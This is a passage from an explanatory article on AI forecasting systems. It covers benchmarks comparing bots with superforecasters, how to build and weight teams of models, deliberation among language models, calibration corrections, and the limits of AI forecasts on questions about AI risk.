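*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, which FRI published after the tournament, names finding and validating ways to elicit low probabilities as one of FRI's five research priorities. FRI's 2025 review of the XPT's resolved questions still listed such methods as future work. In the meantime, an organizer can ask each panelist to estimate the same risk in both formats, show them any contradiction and let them decide which number they meant. This would catch cases in which a person's estimate changes by a factor of a thousand only because of the format,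 though it would not make the forecast accurate.

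## What changes when some of the forecasters are AI systems?

By late 2026 the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as highly skilled people on questions that resolve within months. An organizer can run dozens of them on every question for little money, and so can easily test how many members a group needs and whether they should see one another's answers. So far, small teams of strong and dissimilar systems have done best. AI systems have not shown the same skill on questions about AI progress, and nobody can yet check their forecasts of AI's dangers.

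### How close are AI systems to the best people?

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), asks AI systems about events that have not happened yet. Half of its questions come from templates applied to data series such as stock prices. The other half, the market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. An earlier FRI update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, behind the superforecasters' 0.081, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, give or take a year.

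In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap this large about 41% of the time. The margins of error overlap so much that FRI considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

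The human forecasts in this comparison are old. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the data, 39 superforecasters answered the questions once, on July 21, 2024. FRI has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and that estimate becomes less reliable each month. FRI planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July comparison in late November.

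The design of the comparison gave each side some advantage. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated, although teamwork and updating are a large part of their method. On the other hand, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier announcement complained that the benchmark compared a single AI model with the median of a human crowd, which gave the people the benefit of averaging. Cassi's system partly answers that complaint because it combines several models.

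Everyone who answers the market questions, including the superforecasters, can see the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the price on the due date and found 442 of them significantly less accurate. After a correction for running so many tests, none was significantly more accurate, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. FRI runs its own models with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the median model scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

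Combining these forecasts may add little information if they all start from the same market price. In 77 of the 531 sets that Dominus checked for resemblance, the forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. This doesn't prove copying, since well-informed forecasters should often agree with a good market. But the average of those 77 sets would be close to the market price, so an analyst should not extremize it.

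### Choosing a team of bots

Metaculus has a more recent human benchmark. In each season of its contest for AI programs, or bots, a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions. The bot team's score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave, so zero means a tie. The table lists the seasonal scores that Wilson reports and converts each into the probability that the bots would have given to an outcome the professionals called 70% likely, if every question had produced the average score.

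| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability when the professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer gap was far too small to show that the professionals were really better. Individually they still had an edge, as four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, on August 20, while it was still running. De Neufville works with Preseen, which builds such agents.

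The choice of bots also made a large difference in the summer results. The ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08, equivalent to giving 62% where the professionals gave 70%.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how the organizers built the bot team a season earlier. They ranked the bots on 198 scored questions that the professionals did not answer, chose the ten with the highest total scores, and tested the team on 99 other questions. Using the same questions for both steps would have favored bots that had been lucky on them. Metaculus combined the members' forecasts as it does for its Community Prediction, taking the median for yes-or-no questions and averaging the distributions for numerical ones, except that it gave recent forecasts no extra weight.

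Metaculus then varied the size of the spring team. The top-ranked bot scored −4.5 alone, and teams of two to ten all scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew larger, then leveled off at about 50 members. The differences among the small teams were too noisy to identify a best size.

Nikos Bosse found the opposite among Metaculus's human users in 2023, when the full crowd beat small groups of proven forecasters. One likely reason for the difference is that people skip questions they know nothing about, whereas most bots answer nearly everything. Many of the bots were also weak. Metaculus entered about 65 that used the same prompt with different models, and only one reached the top 20 in the spring.

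The strong bots may also share many of their errors. In a survey of the spring bot makers, the ten best-placed outside respondents all used a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5 in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. A team of ten such bots may contain far fewer than ten independent opinions. The developer Jan Flatley-Feldman included xAI's Grok in the highest-ranked open-source bot because its forecasts were less correlated with those of the other models.

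The two teams also worked differently. The professionals had three days for each question, saw one another's forecasts and could discuss them in comments. The bots had an hour and a half and answered separately. The contest therefore compares a team of people who could confer to a group of bots that each forecast alone, and the bots might also gain something from conferring.

### When language models read one another's forecasts

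Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether deliberation improves language models' forecasts, using all 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's bot contest in the second quarter of 2025. The models worked in groups of three. Each model made a forecast and explained it, then read all three forecasts and explanations and forecast again. The group's forecast in each round was the median of the three.

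Some groups mixed OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini Pro 2.5, while others consisted of three copies of one model. Schneider and Schramm also varied the evidence. They had a model condense Metaculus users' comments on each question into three packets. Either every member received all three packets, or each received a different one. The table gives the log loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

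| Group | Evidence | Before reading others' forecasts | After | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | One packet each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three different models | All packets | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three copies of one model | One packet each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Three copies of one model | All packets | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4% after the exchange, but groups of identical models did not. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies of one model share training data and architecture, so they probably make the same mistakes. Reading each other's reasons would then give them little new information. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment did not measure how strongly the models' errors were correlated.

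The result is also fragile. Only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and it would not have been with a correction for running four tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.0125.

The results from before the exchange may be more useful to someone building a group. The mixed groups already had a lower log loss than the identical ones, by 0.042 with separate packets and 0.024 with all packets. Taking the median of different models' forecasts therefore appears to have helped at least as much as letting the models read one another's forecasts. Some of that difference could be chance, but using different models requires nothing extra.

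Schneider and Schramm had expected the exchange to help most when each model held different evidence, as it should in a human team whose members have read different articles, but it helped about equally when they didn't. Even models that worked alone were not significantly more accurate with the packets than without them. Because the packets were of little use, the experiment can't show whether models are good at pooling useful facts that only one of them has. The condensed comments in the packets may have lost important details or made the models overconfident.

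The gain was also small compared with other changes. An improvement of 0.020 in log loss equals two points on Metaculus's scale, and the professionals led the bots by 20 points in the season that supplied these questions. A year later the gap had nearly closed. Most of that progress must have come from better models and better research tools. Schneider and Schramm also expected the underlying model's ability to be the dominant factor.

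### Resolving disagreements and correcting caution

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way to use disagreement among AI forecasters, developed by researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents research a question separately, each deciding what to search for next from what it has already found. Single runs were unstable. An agent might miss a key article or rely too heavily on the wrong historical rate, so another run on the same question could give a quite different answer.

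Averaging the runs was hard to beat. When the researchers instead had a language model read all the forecasts and write a final one, the result was much less accurate than the simple mean because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a supervisor agent that looks for points on which the runs disagree, searches for evidence about them, and only then makes a forecast. A human panel could copy this procedure by spending its meeting on a list of factual disagreements and assigning someone to look up each one.

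The researchers then adjust the result statistically, because language models tend to forecast too close to 50%. A model may forecast 60% when the evidence supports 85%, or 95% when something is already certain. Alur and colleagues suspect that this caution comes from training models on people's ratings of their answers. The correction, Platt scaling, multiplies the log odds as extremizing does, but can also add a constant. Analysts usually fit the multiplier and the constant to questions that have resolved.

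Extremizing a human panel's average mainly makes up for evidence that the members don't share. An AI model's hedging is a bias in each forecast, so it needs correcting even if there is only one forecaster. An analyst who combines several hedging models with different evidence would face both problems and could not distinguish them using the forecasts alone.

As with human panels, analysts should not apply such a correction to small risks. Turning 60% into 85% requires multiplying the log odds by 4.3, and the same multiplier would reduce a 1% risk of catastrophe to less than one in 300 million.

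### When adding members doesn't help

Alur and colleagues also tested their system on 1,610 questions from active prediction markets. It was slightly less accurate than the market prices, but combining the two gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone. The system's errors must have differed enough from the market's to make up for its lower accuracy.

A tournament on business ventures had the opposite result. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. AI models compared every pair in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and predicted which project would raise more. The study turned these answers into rankings and later compared them with the money raised. Three investors with MBAs and 346 managers received the same information as the models.

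The people's rankings had correlations of between 0.04 and 0.45 with the actual ranking. Several leading models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and ordered about 79% of pairs correctly. Combining models, people, or both never beat Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

This is weaker evidence against combining forecasts than it may seem, because the researchers learned which model was best only after the projects closed, and with 30 projects luck probably contributed to its lead. An organizer who had to choose a model beforehand might have picked a worse one, and averaging protects against that mistake. Still, the tournament shows the danger of including much weaker forecasters.

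A little algebra shows when a weaker partner helps. Suppose that two forecasters' errors average zero, that the better one's typical error (its standard deviation) is 1 and the weaker one's is k, and that their errors have a correlation of r. The error variance of the equal-weight average is

(1 + k² + 2rk) / 4.

This is below 1, the better forecaster's own error variance, only if k² + 2rk is less than 3.

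| Correlation between errors | Largest typical error at which the weaker partner still helps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 times the better one's |
| 0.5 | 1.30 times |
| 0.8 | 1.11 times |

If one forecaster's errors are 1.5 times as large as another's, averaging the two equally beats using the stronger one alone when their errors are independent, but does worse when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the second case, the best weight for the weaker forecaster is about 14%, which lowers the error variance by only 4%. An equal mix of people and AI models can easily be worse than the stronger side alone, so the weights should be based on how each side did on resolved questions.

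### People who forecast with AI help

People can also consult an AI system before they forecast. In an experiment that Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported in 2024, 991 people answered forecasting questions with the help of a chatbot. Some used one instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and others used one instructed to be overconfident and ignore historical rates. Both groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, whose weaker chatbot did not discuss forecasts. The overconfident chatbot also improved accuracy, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the facts and arguments in the conversation, or from thinking about the question for longer.

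Csaszar and colleagues cite other experiments on business judgments that found less benefit. In Kanis and colleagues (2026), using AI changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic problem but did not necessarily improve their predictions, especially under time pressure. In Camuffo and colleagues (2026), the design of the assistant affected whether users examined its advice critically or simply accepted it.

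If everyone on a panel consults the same assistant, their forecasts may become more alike. Schoenegger and colleagues did not consistently find that this made the crowd's combined forecast worse. But their participants were ordinary people with few prior views on the questions, and a panel of specialists may have more independent knowledge to lose.

Suppose five specialists put the chance of an event at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, then consult an assistant that says 20%, and each moves halfway toward it. Their forecasts become 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%. The mean falls from 30% to 25%, the same result an analyst would get by averaging the original mean with the assistant's forecast. But the analyst can no longer choose how much weight the assistant gets, and may not even know how much it got. The range has also halved, so the specialists appear to agree much more than they did before. Asking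 each person for a forecast before they open the assistant avoids both problems, as a private first round does for panels that discuss their forecasts.

AI systems can also consult human forecasts. In another study by Schoenegger and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate when they were shown the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. Like the ForecastBench systems that received a market price, the models seem to have used the human forecast less effectively than a plain average would.

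### Questions about AI and its dangers

Most of this evidence comes from questions about events a few weeks or months away. Alexander, who spoke to people at FRI, describes several kinds of question on which AI forecasters remain unproven.

A government might want to know the chance of a major AI accident if it requires companies to test their models, and the chance if it does not. About a year before Alexander's article, FRI found that AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters, and FRI was preparing a new test.

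Some mistakes in conditional forecasts can be found before the outcome is known. If a system estimates the risk at 4% with a testing law and 10% without one, and gives the law a 30% chance of passing, its overall forecast has to be 8.2%. An overall forecast of 3% would be inconsistent with those estimates. Checking thousands of forecasts in this way would be tedious for people and easy for AI systems, though forecasts that are consistent can still be wrong.

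Policymakers usually want to know the effect of a law, which is harder to forecast because the same accident can both prompt the law and raise the estimated risk. One remedy is to forecast outcomes under many combinations of background conditions and compare cases that differ only in the law. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

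FRI is testing this kind of forecast with Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on from there many times to see what the decision caused. But a game has fixed rules and a known list of possible actions, so skill at predicting it may not carry over to predicting the effects of laws about a new technology.

Alexander reports that both human and AI superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution to one in September. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubted that AI is different from other forecasting subjects. One surprise at 5% would be weak evidence that it is, but this one followed years of underestimates.

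The instructions that developers give their bots may contribute. Metaculus prompts its own bots with a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for most questions, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring contest resolved No. On questions about AI benchmarks, it encourages the same habit that misled superforecasters. Because all of these bots receive the same prompt, averaging their forecasts would not remove the error.

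Long-range skill is especially hard to establish for AI systems. Researchers can look up what a person predicted ten years ago, but today's models have no such record. Some tests instead ask a current model to forecast from the viewpoint of, say, 2016 and score its answers against what has happened since. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons why such tests mislead. The model's training data may already contain the outcome, and a search tool may retrieve articles written after the supposed date of the forecast. Alur and colleagues had to build checks for the second problem even on recent questions. A reliable record of ten-year AI forecasts will therefore take ten years to collect, and by then developers will have replaced the systems that made the forecasts.

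Running one model a hundred times on a question about existential risk and averaging the answers would give a precise estimate of that model's usual answer, but it would not show that the answer is right. Adding other models may not solve this, because they have learned from many of the same human arguments about the subject. AI systems may be more useful for testing how to word the question. Researchers could ask a model for the same risk as a percentage and as odds, hundreds of times each, and see which wordings produce contradictory answers before asking a human panel. They would still have to check that people react to the wording in the same way.
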